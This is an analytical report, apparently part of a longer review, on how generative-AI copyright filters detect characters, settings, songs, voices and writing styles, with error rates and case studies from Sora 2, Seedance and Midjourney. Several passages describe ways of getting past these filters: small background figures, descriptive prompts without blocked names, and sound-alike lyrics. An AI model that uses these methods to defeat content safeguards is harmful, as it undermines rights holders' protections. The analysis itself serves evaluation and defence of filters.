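No published detector or audit appears to report how well filters recognise fictional settings. The fourteen-generator audit by Hoag and colleagues covered characters, celebrities and logos. The earlier tests they list covered characters, logos, artistic styles and a group of 25 topics from films, games and brands. None of these tests has a category for places.

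Chowdhury and Tonmoy's video detector reached 99.6% accuracy, but they prompted the generators for the character's facial structure and costume along with the lighting and mood. Their result therefore also does not show whether the detector would recognise the background without the character.

Man, Wei and Chen (2025), in *Copyright Infringement Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Differential Privacy*, report a separate result for architecture, but they tested whether a generator had learned a particular building, not whether a filter could recognise that building in a finished picture. They trained copies of the generator to learn or to forget the building and measured how much the pictures changed. A large change suggested that the original generator had already learned the building. For 139 buildings and four generators, the AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.95. The method requires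 access to the generator's internal parameters, and the collection has no category for fictional sets.

The claim that filters miss fictional locations therefore rests on reported examples, such as a space battle that Sora 2 produced after OpenAI had tightened its filter, and on inference from the tests with heritage sites, streets and film stills. The inference is reasonable, because a fictional setting without its characters resembles many other places and has few distinctive features. The reported examples are weaker evidence, because OpenAI may never have designed its filter to detect settings.

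A tester could measure recognition directly by using the same generator to make pictures of well-known film sets, empty of people, and of generic sets of the same type. People who know the films would first have to confirm which pictures resemble the film sets. The tester could then run a detector, given reference pictures of each film set, and count how many of the confirmed pictures it misses and how many generic corridors, hotels and castles it wrongly identifies as film sets.

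## Video generators under copyright pressure, 2025 and 2026

OpenAI launched Sora 2, a video generator with an app for sharing the results, on 30 September 2025. At first, users could generate almost any cartoon character. Just over a week later, the service was refusing even some public-domain characters, but a journalist could still generate Godzilla. OpenAI published error rates for several of Sora 2's filters, but none for copyrighted characters.

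### Sora 2's checks and their error rates

Like ChatGPT's image generator, Sora 2 checked the prompt and any uploaded picture before generation and the result afterwards. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), software examined each finished video's frames, a transcript of its sound and a written description of the scene. Classifiers screened for child sexual abuse material, and a reasoning model screened for other prohibited content. OpenAI also set stricter thresholds for the app's public feed, so a video that passed the output filter could still be excluded from the feed.

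To test these checks, OpenAI collected thousands of prompts that testers had written to get around the rules. It ran them through a "helpful-only" version of Sora 2, which lacked the usual training to refuse and so was more likely to produce rule-breaking videos for the filter to catch. OpenAI reported recall and the share of harmless videos that the filter let through. The table converts that share into a false-positive rate and estimates d′ with the two-normal-curve model.

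| Category | Recall | False-positive rate | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 5.4% | 4.4 |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 0.9% | 4.2 |
| Sexual content using a person's likeness | 98.4% | 2.4% | 4.1 |
| Political persuasion | 95.5% | 1.3% | 3.9 |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 3.0% | 3.5 |
| Other sexual content | 96.0% | 3.8% | 3.5 |

Hate has a higher d′ here than violence or most sexual content, the opposite of what several tests of image filters found, possibly because people in videos often say hateful words aloud, so the words appear in the transcript. The result also depends on how closely the harmless videos resembled violations, and OpenAI did not publish those videos.

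The table has no row for characters, styles or other copyrighted material because OpenAI gave no figures for them. OpenAI also didn't list copyright among the subjects its outside testers covered. In March 2026, OpenAI mentioned blocks on music that imitates living artists, but still gave no method or error rate for fictional characters.

### October 2025

OpenAI initially let Sora 2 use characters unless their owners objected. TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Stresses Hollywood’s Uneasy Alliance With AI* reports that studios learned of this policy only a few days before the launch and could not exclude a whole catalogue with one request. Users soon filled the app with clips such as SpongeBob SquarePants swearing at a police officer during a traffic stop. 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails* describes others showing SpongeBob in a Nazi uniform and Pikachus on a grill.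 These clips are poor evidence about detection because OpenAI allowed such characters by default.

On 3 October, OpenAI began to block more of them. Sam Altman promised owners more detailed control over their characters, closer to an opt-in system, and warned that some videos would still get through. On 6 October, the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the big Hollywood studios, demanded "immediate and decisive action".

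Users complained that Sora now refused too much. 404 Media found that it rejected requests for Steamboat Willie and Winnie the Pooh, both in the public domain. When the reporter asked for Dracula in Paris, the app warned of possible "similarity to third-party content".

TheWrap's reporter tested the new blocks at about the same time and soon got a video with Godzilla dancing in the background. Another video showed a flight through a trench like the one on the Death Star, the space station in *Star Wars*, with the villains' TIE fighters in pursuit. The reporter also found videos that looked like the cartoon *South Park* or the game *Grand Theft Auto V*.

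### What could explain each result

| Target | Result | Prompt wording | Output detection | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat Willie, Winnie the Pooh | Refused | The name was on a blocklist | The filter confused the free version with a protected one | OpenAI chose to block every version |
| Dracula | Refused | The name was on a blocklist | The filter took a generic vampire for one from a film | OpenAI preferred to be cautious |
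| Godzilla in the background | Allowed | The prompt did not trigger the filter | The figure was too small or unclear | The owner's characters were not yet blocked |
| Trench with TIE fighters | Allowed | The prompt did not trigger the filter | The filter did not recognise the vehicles or the setting | The block covered only characters |
| *South Park* and *Grand Theft Auto* looks | Allowed | The prompt did not trigger the filter | The filter did not recognise the style | OpenAI allowed studio styles |

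The simplest explanation for the refusals is a check on the prompt. A blocklist that includes "Winnie the Pooh" cannot distinguish the bear in A. A. Milne's 1926 book, which anyone in the United States may use, from Disney's bear in a red shirt. A generator that receives only the name may well draw Disney's version, so the refusal could have prevented an infringing video. Dracula comes from an 1897 novel, but Universal's 1931 film was still under copyright, and OpenAI may have blocked the name for that reason.

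The app's message does not show whether Sora blocked the name or a finished video, but the waiting time would be a better clue. A refusal within a second or two almost certainly comes from the prompt filter, because generating a video takes longer than that. A refusal after a long wait suggests that the output filter blocked a finished video.

The trench video does not prove that filters miss fictional settings. TheWrap describes the trench only as similar to the Death Star's, but calls the TIE fighters "actual" ones. A TIE fighter has a ball-shaped cockpit between two large flat panels, so it should be easier to detect than the trench. Disney had sent OpenAI a letter telling it to exclude all of the company's works, so the filter probably didn't miss the fighters for lack of an objection. However, Altman had promised control over characters, and OpenAI may not have set the filter to look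 for spaceships.

The two studio styles most likely appeared because OpenAI's policy allowed them. OpenAI had defended allowing such styles in March 2025, when users were making pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli. Users may also have made these videos before OpenAI tightened the filter, since TheWrap describes them as "still up". Several other videos showed Bob Ross, the television painter who died in 1995, although the system card ruled out public figures. OpenAI was allowing historical figures at the time, so these may not have been errors either.

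A prompt filter that relied heavily on names could explain both kinds of error, since it would refuse a prompt that named Dracula and accept a description of a scene that contained no forbidden word. Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this, because TheWrap did not publish its prompts or say how many attempts failed. The successes are compatible with quite a good filter, because someone who tries 20 times against a filter that stops 95% of attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one video through.

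### Why a background character can get through

Most tests of character detection ask for a picture of the character, which then tends to fill much of the frame. VLMs caught nearly every famous character under those conditions. Godzilla is just as famous, but when it appears in the distance, a filter has fewer details to work with. Many image models also shrink a picture before processing it. Shrinking a frame from 1,280 pixels wide to 512 reduces a Godzilla 100 pixels tall to 40 pixels and removes much of the detail in its face and scales.

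Checking several frames gives a video filter more chances to detect a concept, but also more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose a filter checks ten frames and blocks the video if any of them scores above a threshold. If errors in different frames are independent, the operator can block only 1% of harmless videos by setting the threshold so that it flags about 0.1% of harmless frames. The chance of catching a video that should be blocked is then 1 − (1 − r)¹⁰, where r is the recall for a single frame at that threshold.

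| | Separation d′ | Recall per frame | Recall per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, clear figure | 3 | 46% | almost 100% |
| Small figure | 1 | 2% | 17% |

These invented cases overstate the benefit of extra frames because frames from one shot look alike. A filter that misses a small Godzilla in the first frame will probably miss it in the next nine. In its descriptions of Sora, OpenAI mentions "multiple video frames" but doesn't give the number or the resolution.

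Size cannot explain every character that got through. TheWrap reports that Warner Bros. Discovery found Rick and Morty, the title characters of one of its animated series, on Sora despite the blocks, though these videos, too, could have dated from before the change. A tester could measure the effect of size by requesting the same character at several distances and having people confirm that it is recognisable in each video. Filters probably catch famous characters most reliably when the character is the subject of the picture.

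### The end of Sora

In December 2025, Disney agreed to let Sora users make videos with more than 200 of its characters. EMARKETER's *OpenAI to discontinue Sora app as Disney exits partnership* describes a three-year agreement and a planned $1 billion investment in OpenAI. To carry out the agreement, OpenAI would have had to make its filters allow images they were supposed to block two months earlier. A tester who found Disney characters on Sora would then have needed to know the contract's terms to tell whether the filter had failed.

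The agreement collapsed in March 2026, when OpenAI announced it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributes the decision to a shortage of computing power and a narrower focus on business products, so the closure is not evidence that the filter failed. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the app closed on 26 April, and the version for software developers was due to follow on 24 September. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported on talks to bring the model back through a start-up co-founded by film producer Jeffrey Katzenberg.

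### ByteDance's Seedance

The Chinese company ByteDance released its video generator Seedance 2.0 in February 2026 and met the same objections. A generated video of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt on a rooftop went viral, and five studios sent legal warnings within days. Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026) reports that the MPA then sent its first cease-and-desist letter to a major AI company. The MPA accused ByteDance of copying "distinctive characters and other copyright-protected elements" and asked it to confirm specific countermeasures in writing within a week.

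"Other elements" can include places. The European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026), an advice service on intellectual property, says the MPA complained about recognisable worlds and scenes as well as characters. ByteDance's March response, described in The Next Web's *ByteDance adds watermarking and IP guardrails to Seedance 2.0* (2026), was narrower and included a ban on making videos from pictures of real faces, a block on copyrighted characters, watermarks and monitoring for violations. A watermark helps show which generator made a video, but it cannot identify the character in it.

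The face rule is the easiest of these to enforce, because the software only has to detect whether an upload contains a real face, without identifying the person. The Next Web mentions reports that users could still generate figures that evoked a protected character without quite reproducing it. The reports are vague, and some of these figures may have been different enough that the filter was right to allow them.

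ByteDance announced the March safeguards for CapCut, its video editing app. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* lists the block on uploads with real faces or copyrighted characters as a CapCut feature, and notes that other companies also sold access to Seedance 2.0. A video made through one of those companies is poor evidence about CapCut's filter.

In August 2026, the MPA and ByteDance signed a memorandum on safeguards. TheWrap's *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* reports that the memorandum covers the video and image models in TikTok, CapCut and the Dreamina app, and that the newer Seedance 2.5 and the newer image generator Seedream 5.0 Pro have stronger protections. Neither side has explained how the protections work or whether they extend to settings and styles. TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute*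 (2026) reports that the MPA credits ByteDance with acting on its feedback. This is some evidence of improvement, since the MPA had good reason to complain if nothing had changed.

The Next Web's *ByteDance signs a copyright pact with Hollywood's MPA* points out that outsiders cannot assess undisclosed safeguards, and that ByteDance could quietly loosen them. It describes refusing to draw Iron Man as a solvable engineering problem, and calls output filters "the easy part" of the dispute compared with whether ByteDance was allowed to train on films. That is true if the filter only has to block Iron Man, but much less so if it also has to allow other armoured heroes.

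### VN.ai's audit

VN.ai, a start-up that checks generative models for copyright infringement, published its first quarterly report on fifteen popular models in October 2026. Фильм Про's *Midjourney возглавила антирейтинг нейросетей по нарушению авторских прав голливудских студий*, a Russian summary of an article in the Hollywood trade paper Deadline, gives the main results. Version 8.1 of the image generator Midjourney reproduced studios' characters more often than any other model. All fifteen models produced at least one protected character that the user had not named.

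VN.ai also measured what it calls brand safety. A model violates it by placing a known character in an unsuitable scene, such as one with violence or drugs. Midjourney did this for 37% of text prompts. MiniMax H3, a Chinese video generator, did it in 55% of tests that started from a picture.

The two percentages come from different tasks. A video generator given a starting picture of SpongeBob only has to keep him recognisable, whereas a generator given a text prompt has to draw him from scratch. A service could also block the picture-based request by checking the upload. The higher figure for MiniMax therefore does not show that its output filter is worse than Midjourney's.

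"At least once" is an even weaker measure, because it depends on the number of attempts. A model that draws a protected character in 1% of attempts has a 95% chance of drawing one at least once in 300 attempts. Deadline's results, as summarised, do not include the number of prompts, the refusal rates or the accuracy of whoever judged the pictures. Sony AI reported all three for its audit of fourteen image generators.

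Seedance 2.5 did much better after the studios' legal demands. This fits the MPA's account, but ByteDance had also released a new model, so the improvement may come from the generator, the filters or both. VN.ai has a commercial interest in the findings, since companies are more likely to pay for its checks if they believe infringement is common. VN.ai may still be right in its ranking, particularly as it names Midjourney, which studios had already sued for not filtering characters.

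### The filter that studios want from Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in a federal court in California on 11 June 2025. *Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney* (Radel-Cormann, 2025) describes it as the first case by major Hollywood studios against a generative AI company. Warner Bros. sued a few months later, and the court combined the cases.

Most copyright suits against AI companies concern training. Disney and Universal also want the court to make Midjourney adopt tools that stop users from generating pictures based on characters such as Darth Vader, Iron Man and the Disney princesses, according to *These Aren't the Droids You're Looking For*, an analysis by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel. They argue that competitors already have such tools and that Midjourney leaves them out to make more money. The demand could survive even if courts decide that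 training on copyrighted works is lawful.

Midjourney replied that it could not actively police tens of millions of users and relied on notices from copyright owners, as Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* reports. Removing a picture after a notice would not stop the next user from generating a new Darth Vader. Midjourney already moderates other content, and according to *The (Media) Empire Strikes Back*, an analysis by the law firm Sterne Kessler, these efforts backfired in the case. The studios can argue that a company able to block some kinds of pictures could block their characters too.

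The characters that the studios name are among the easiest to catch, and a blocklist would stop many requests before Midjourney generated an image. But a court that ordered filtering would also have to decide how many errors are acceptable. If 1% of Midjourney's pictures showed a protected character, a filter that caught 95% of those pictures and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would block slightly more harmless pictures than infringing ones. If the court tolerated fewer misses, it would have to accept more blocking of harmless pictures, such as those of other knights, robots and princesses.

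In July 2026, the two sides were arguing over evidence, with Midjourney wanting the studios to reveal their internal use of AI, according to Grant's *Midjourney strikes back* (2026). Midjourney has also asked for judgment against the studios' claims. In a filing reported on 25 August in MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026), it argued that the studios had not shown the "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement of infringement that Supreme Court precedent requires. The case was still in progress when VN.ai published its audit in October.

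## Music and prose

With music and prose, as with images, a generator can reproduce a particular recording or passage, rework it into something new but recognisable, or imitate only the style of the person who made it. Here too, software matches copies far more reliably than reworkings. Style is not always the hardest to detect, however, because some pianists and writers have habits that software can measure even though people struggle to describe them.

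### Fingerprints and cover versions

An audio fingerprint is the musical counterpart of a perceptual hash. It is computed from a spectrogram, a chart of how loud each frequency is at each moment. Shazam's method stores pairs of peaks in this chart. *Applicability and Generalization of Audio Fingerprinting Methods to Speech* (2026) describes a Philips method that instead compares the energy in neighbouring frequency bands from one moment to the next.

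Peak pairs depend on exact frequencies and timing. Raising a song by two semitones multiplies every frequency by about 1.12. A listener still recognises the song, but few of the stored codes match. In *Robust Neural Audio Fingerprinting using Music Foundation Models*, Singh, Bhat and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks on stretched, pitch-shifted, compressed and filtered recordings. Networks already trained on a large music collection produced better fingerprints than networks trained from scratch. *PeakNetFP* (2025) keeps the peaks but processes them with a neural network, which makes the fingerprint robust to extreme changes of speed.

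A cover version has no audio in common with the original, so software has to compare the melody and harmony. In *Towards Robust Version Identification in the Wild*, Hachmeier, Araz and colleagues (2026) used a spectrogram whose rows correspond to musical notes, with twelve rows per octave. If a singer performs the song in a higher key, the whole pattern moves up without changing shape. A neural network converts the pattern to an embedding and is trained to match versions of the same song despite changes in pitch and tempo.

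Hachmeier and colleagues collected 1.1 million recordings, including amateur covers, karaoke tracks and guitar lessons from YouTube. They then further trained CLEWS, a leading version-identification model from 2025, on about 480,000 of them. For each recording in a test collection, the model ranked all the others by similarity. A score of 1 would mean the other versions of the song always came first. The retrained model scored between 0.78 and 0.86 on six collections and 0.71 on a smaller set of YouTube covers. These are good results, but a ranking involves no threshold, so they do not measure how many covers a filter would catch.

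### Songs that a generator has reworked

In *Towards AI-Generated Music Plagiarism Detection as a Version Identification Problem*, Koutsikos, Prokopiou and colleagues (2026) tested the original version of CLEWS with a threshold. They took 70 real plagiarism allegations and cut out the 20-second passages said to be similar. Three open generators then reworked the passages. MusicGen followed the notes sounding at each moment, AudioLDM 2 used the passage as a general reference, and MGE-LDM kept one part, such as the bass, and generated new music around it.

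The table shows recall for CLEWS with a simple distance threshold and for a classifier trained on its embeddings.

| Passage compared with the original | Distance threshold | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Same recording, pitch or tempo changed | 95.2% | 99.3% |
| Human song accused of plagiarism | 30.6% | 86.5% |
| AI reworking | 15.0% | 56.5% |
| AI reworking, pitch or tempo changed | 10.3% | 50.0% |

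An unusually strict threshold does not explain the low recall for AI reworkings, since the published precision and recall imply that the threshold flagged about 1% of the harmless pairs, many of which the researchers had chosen because CLEWS scored them as similar. MusicGen and AudioLDM 2 had already moved the embeddings almost as far from the original as possible, so changing the pitch afterwards made little further difference.

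The trained classifier compares two embeddings difference by difference, rather than adding the differences into one distance, and learns which ones tend to change when someone reworks a song. This raised recall a great deal, but it also raised the false-positive rate to about 6%, and roughly four fifths of the false alarms were in the two AI categories. Over the whole test, d′ increased only from about 1.7 to 2.0. At a 1% false-positive rate, the classifier would catch about 37% of all copies and reworkings, compared with 26% for the threshold.

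Even this gain is uncertain. In a preliminary test, Koutsikos and colleagues trained a classifier only on markers of whether the excerpts contained singing. It scored higher on their combined measure of precision and recall than the final system, although it had no information about melody or harmony. They removed the markers, but the final classifier could still be using other accidental differences between the matching and harmless pairs.

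In scoring the human songs, the researchers also treated every allegation of copying as correct. Some of the accused songwriters may have copied nothing, and the detector would then be right to find no match. The AI reworkings may have been easier to detect than real ones, because the researchers put the original singing back in, with altered pitch and tempo. They did not test the commercial song generators Suno and Udio, which they said had no suitable way to supply a reference recording.

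Users can also get a known song out of a generator by typing its lyrics. *Ghost in the Encoder* (2026) describes an experiment in which this still worked after the researchers replaced the words with similar-sounding ones, such as "Bob's confetti" for "mom's spaghetti". A prompt filter that looks for known lyrics would probably miss the altered words, but version identification might recognise the melody in the result.

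### Thirty pianists

A filter for music "in the style of" an artist can rely only on the artist's habits if the melody and harmony are new. In *Learning Jazz Pianist Style with Cross-Attention Conditioning*, Edwards, Maezawa and Dixon (2026) tested whether software could recognise 30 jazz pianists by their habits. They converted solo recordings to lists of notes with their timing, length and loudness, which removed the sound of the piano and the room. A classifier then named the right pianist for 90.2% of single excerpts of about 300 notes, and combining several excerpts from each performance raised its accuracy to 155 of 156 performances.

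Edwards and colleagues also trained a generator on the 12 pianists whose styles were easiest to tell apart. It received the opening notes of a real performance and continued in the same pianist's style. A classifier recognised the intended pianist in 70% of the excerpts from these continuations, compared with 37% when the generator had the opening notes but no information about who was playing. The rate was 96% for Hank Jones and 29% for Cedar Walton. For Andy Laverne it was 35%, although the classifier recognised his real recordings very well, so the generator had probably not learned to reproduce his style.

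The styles that the generator did learn were close to the real ones. A new classifier trained only on generated music identified the pianist in 95% of real performances. For painters, Su and colleagues found much weaker transfer between real and generated works.

Pianists may be an unusually easy case. The classifier chose from a short list and could not answer that the music was by someone else, an option a filter would usually need. Most pop songs also mix the habits of a singer, several musicians and a producer. There is little direct evidence on generated songs. *Ghost in the Encoder* discusses two earlier studies of how commercial generators imitate artists, and calls one descriptive and the other limited to two artists.

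### A singer's voice

A voice is more distinctive than a musical style. It belongs to one person and stays much the same from song to song, so an operator can store an embedding of it and look for matches. Salvi, Koops and Quinton (2025), in *Not All Deepfakes Are Created Equal*, built such a system at Universal Music Group, using a private collection of 134,826 tracks by 2,000 singers. They trained it only on real recordings, because record companies seldom have matching fakes of their artists.

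The table gives equal error rates. An equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the system misses true matches as often as it accepts false ones, so lower is better.

| Test recordings | All tracks | After removing detected fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Universal's commercial recordings | 4.3% | not tested |
| Songs from social media, half of them fake | 19.2% | 15.6% |
| Unaccompanied singing, real and cloned | 30.3% | 16.8% |

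Under the model of two normal curves, 4.3% corresponds to a recall of roughly 87% at a 1% false-positive rate, and 15.6% corresponds to a recall of a little over a third at the same rate.

Much of the difference seems to come from how well the software cloned the voice. For unaccompanied singing, the error rate was 10.7% for real recordings and ranged from 8.8% to 36.1% across cloning methods. Salvi and colleagues listened to the clones with the worst results and found that many did not sound much like the singer. Failing to match those clones to the singer should not count as a miss.

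To exclude poor clones, the researchers added a detector that discards any track it classifies as fake. The error rates fell, but this may be partly because more of the remaining tracks were real recordings, which are easier to identify. A song generator's output filter could not use this step, since all of the generator's output is artificial. The filter would need to measure whether the voice resembles a particular singer, even if it sounds artificial.

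### Shared words and shared meaning

A simple test for copying in text is to count the word sequences that two passages share. Suppose a stored novel contains the sentence "The old clockmaker locked his shop at dusk and walked home along the frozen canal." It has 15 words and therefore 12 overlapping four-word sequences, from "The old clockmaker locked" to "along the frozen canal".

| New sentence | Shared four-word sequences |
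|---|---|
| The old clockmaker locked his shop at nightfall and walked home along the frozen canal. | 8 of 12 |
| When evening came, the elderly watch repairer closed up and followed the icy waterway back to his house. | 0 of 12 |
| Nobody on the committee had read the report before Tuesday. | 0 of 12 |

Changing one word breaks the four sequences that contain it, but a filter would still detect the other eight. The paraphrase tells the same story but shares no two consecutive words with the original, so by this measure it is as different from the novel as the sentence about the committee is. Counting shorter sequences would not help, and lowering the threshold would flag ordinary phrases.

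Measuring semantic similarity makes paraphrases detectable. A language model converts each passage to an embedding that reflects its meaning, so the embedding of a paraphrase is close to that of the original. More elaborate systems compare the events and characters of two stories. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* cites one, AIStorySimilarity, whose scores correlated with human ratings of plot and character at 0.72 to 0.85, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

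But a system that compares meaning can also flag an independent story about a craftsman who walks home in winter, even though copyright protects an author's expression of an idea and leaves the idea free for others. Embeddings of meaning are also poor at finding imitations of style, because a new story in an author's voice may have entirely different events.

### Ten judgements under EU law

PSALM, a framework from the June 2026 study of stylistic appropriation, is meant to separate these kinds of similarity. It uses a language model to make ten judgements about a pair of passages. Six concern similarity in writing style, narrative voice, characters, plot, scene sequence and fictional world. The other four concern reasons the similarity might be lawful: parody, pastiche, quotation, and stock elements that any author in the genre may use.

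Each judgement combines five or six narrower questions. For writing style, the model compares vocabulary, sentence structure, rhythm, rhetorical habits, paragraph organisation, and tone. It rates each comparison on a five-step scale, then combines the ratings into a weighted score between 0 and 1. Vocabulary and sentence structure each count for 20–25%, and tone for only about 5% because it changes more with the subject. The researchers chose these weights themselves, based on legal and literary scholarship.

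The score for stock elements covers settings, character types, plot devices and themes that are standard in a genre. It falls if the passages develop these elements in an original way. PSALM reports this score separately and does not subtract it from the similarity scores. PSALM also gives little weight to generic features when judging similarity, so two stories that each have a mentor score low on characters unless the mentors share specific traits.

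In the main experiment, the score for stock elements was a poor guide to copying. The researchers trained a small Llama model on passages by eleven Dutch authors, and it began to reproduce them almost word for word. Average similarity rose to nearly 1, but the score for stock elements stayed in the middle of the scale, at about 0.5 to 0.67, before and after training. An operator who released every text that scored above 0.5 on this score could therefore release near-verbatim copies.

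Pastiche poses a different difficulty because a convincing imitation of an author's style both raises the similarity score and strengthens the case that the text is a lawful pastiche. PSALM can report both scores, but an output filter must either block the text or allow it.

To validate PSALM, the researchers wrote 50 pairs of passages, five for each judgement, with an intended score for each pair. The model judged every pair five times. About 95% of its scores were close to the intended ones, and the average error was 0.037. Character similarity and pastiche had the largest errors.

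This shows that the model applies the researchers' definitions consistently. The study did not compare PSALM's scores with independent human ratings, so it is unknown whether lawyers or readers would agree with them. The pairs were also deliberately clear examples, and the protocol allowed the researchers to rewrite the instructions for a judgement that failed and test it again.

It is also uncertain whether PSALM detects style when the words are different. The trained model copied so literally that simple word matching also scored close to 1. The researchers then used unlearning to make the model forget some of the works. Exact copies disappeared, and scores for style and narrative voice fell to about 0.25–0.35. The English average for these two had been 0.18 before any training. The small remaining increase could reflect the authors' style, but measures of word overlap also stayed above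 their original level, so some of the authors' wording had survived too.

PSALM would take a lot of work to run as an output filter. A full comparison of two passages involves almost 70 questions, and someone must already have found the right passage to compare, because the system can't search a library for it.

### Writers identified by small words

Authorship attribution works almost the opposite way from PSALM's judgements about plot and character. It often relies on function words such as "of", "by" and "upon", which carry little meaning and appear in texts on any subject. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) recounts the classic 1963 case in which Mosteller and Wallace counted 70 function words to decide whether James Madison or Alexander Hamilton had written twelve disputed *Federalist Papers*. Few readers would notice that one politician wrote "upon" more often than the other,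 but the difference is easy to measure over a long text.

*Syntactic Patterns and Stylistic Functions in Narrative Prose* (2026) describes a standard measure called Delta. For each word, software calculates how many standard deviations a text's usage lies above or below the average for a group of writers, written z. It then compares the text with each candidate author:

Delta = average of |z(text) − z(author)| over all the words counted

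The table shows an invented example with three words.

| Word | Disputed text | Author A | Author B |
|---|---|---|---|
| upon | 1.2 | 1.0 | −0.8 |
| while | −0.5 | −0.7 | 0.4 |
| by | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

The average difference is 0.23 for author A and 1.13 for author B, so A is the more likely author. Real analyses use many more words, because each word alone is weak evidence.

A writer's style is a diffuse target, like a painter's, but a long text, unlike an image, provides new evidence on every page. Suppose a 500-word sample separates one writer from others by d′ = 1. If the evidence in each part of the text is independent, 4,000 words give a d′ of √8, or about 2.8. At a 1% false-positive rate, recall rises from 9% to about 69%. A chatbot's two-paragraph answer may be too short for this to help.

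Both function words and other words reflect an author's style. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) trained a separate language model on each of eight authors and attributed texts, without error, to the author whose model predicted them best. Models given only the function words or only the other words still captured differences between the authors, but less effectively than models given the full text.

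Choosing among eight authors is much easier than naming one without a list. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave current language models a single text with no candidate names, web access or writing samples. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, named the author of 55.4% of 15,136 confidential peer reviews, which 3,342 people had written for a 2020 machine-learning conference.

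Longer texts were easier to attribute here too. On a separate set of 206 recent stories by 187 authors, Fable 5.2 named the author for 4 of the 29 stories under 500 words and 13 of the 30 over 4,000 words. The author's fame mattered even more. The model named the author for only 4% of stories by writers with no profile on the book-rating site Goodreads, but for every story by writers with more than 10,000 ratings there.

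These models use content as well as style to identify authors. Desai and colleagues gave another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, five keywords about the topic of each of 34 research papers and asked it to name two people who worked on the problem. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time with the keywords and 53% of the time with the title and abstract. When it read the full text and had to say who wrote it, it was right for 76% of the papers. Some of the last increase may come from style, but the full text also contains the methods and references.

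Paraphrasing better shows how much the wording contributes. Desai and colleagues had Google's Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to hide the author's style but keep the meaning. Opus 5.5's accuracy on a smaller set of private peer reviews then fell from about 41% to 15%, but on research papers it fell only from 34.7% to 31.4%. The model apparently identifies reviewers mainly by their wording and paper authors mainly by their subject matter.

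An output filter has to recognise imitations, which may copy an author's obvious traits but miss the hidden ones. A generated story in the style of Ernest Hemingway could have short sentences and a bullfight but use "upon" and "while" quite differently from the way he did. A detector based on function words would miss the imitation, even though most readers would recognise the style as Hemingway's.

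Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts and asked it to write two comments in the style of each. The same model then tried to name the user from the comments. It named the right user from at least one imitation for 74 of the 166 accounts that it both knew well and could identify from real comments, and for none of the 149 that it neither knew nor could identify. Because the same model wrote and judged the comments, it may have recognised its own idea of the user. No human readers checked whether the imitations were convincing.

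## What separates the easy cases from the hard ones

Seven properties of a target could explain how easily a filter recognises it. The table rates nine targets on each property, with the easiest at the top. The order and ratings are rough because the tests behind them used different detectors and different harmless examples.

| Target | Usable reference set | Within-class spread | Close near misses | One part settles it | Raters agree | Depends on outside facts | Exposure in training data |
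|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known file | Yes | Very low | Few | Not needed | Yes | No | Not needed |
| Enrolled face | Yes | Low | Few | Yes | Yes | No | Not needed |
| Nudity | No | High | Some | Yes | Mostly | For exceptions | High |
| Famous character | Partly | Medium | Many | Often | Mostly | Rarely | High |
| Landmark | Partly | Low | Varies | Often | Yes | No | Varies |
| Reworked song | Partly | High | Some | No | Disputed | Sometimes | Varies |
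| Artist's style | Partly | High | Many | No | Partly | Sometimes | Varies |
| Hateful image | For symbols | High | Many | For symbols | Less often | Often | Low |
| Fictional setting without characters | Untested | Untested | Many | Seldom | Untested | Rarely | Unknown |

No single factor explains why some concepts are easier to detect than others. Reworked songs have a reference recording, yet a leading version-identification model caught only 15% of AI reworkings. Nudity has no reference set, but one visible body part is usually enough to detect it. Superman appears in many training pictures, and Claude 3.5 still flagged about 90% of his lookalikes.

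Two of the properties limit what any detector can achieve. No detector can match all raters when they disagree about a picture, and none can tell from the picture alone when the answer depends on consent or a doctor's request. Researchers have measured the effects of spread and exposure more directly.

### Why spread alone does not explain difficulty

In *Dominant vs. Dominated*, Jeong and Lee (2025) compared how much a generator's training pictures vary across concepts. They searched the LAION collection for captions naming landmarks, characters, artists and everyday objects such as mugs and umbrellas, then measured the distances between the pictures' CLIP embeddings.

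| Category | Median distance between pictures |
|---|---|
| Landmarks | 0.308 |
| Characters | 0.442 |
| Artists | 0.466 |
| Everyday objects | 0.467 |

Variation in appearance does not by itself determine how hard a concept is to detect. Everyday objects varied as much as the artists' pictures, yet image models have recognised mugs and umbrellas for years and still recognise styles poorly. Landmarks varied least, but in the test on Philippine heritage sites, the weakest model scored only 58.5% when the alternatives were similar buildings.

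The distances are only a rough guide. Jeong and Lee describe them as distances within a category, so it is unclear whether each pair showed the same kind of object. If some pairs compared a mug with an umbrella, mugs alone may differ from one another by less than 0.467. A search for "Van Gogh" may also return phone cases and posters, and "Woody" and "Thor" can refer to other people.

How much a concept's examples vary probably doesn't determine by itself how easy the concept is to detect. Mugs differ in colour, size and printed pattern, but nearly all have a handle on the side of a cylinder. Colour doesn't help distinguish mugs from bowls, so a good detector ignores it. If the handle alone separates mugs from bowls by d′ = 4, the detector can catch 95% of mugs at a 1% false-positive rate, however much their colours vary. A painter's style has no comparable feature that appears in nearly every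 painting and distinguishes it from other painters' work.

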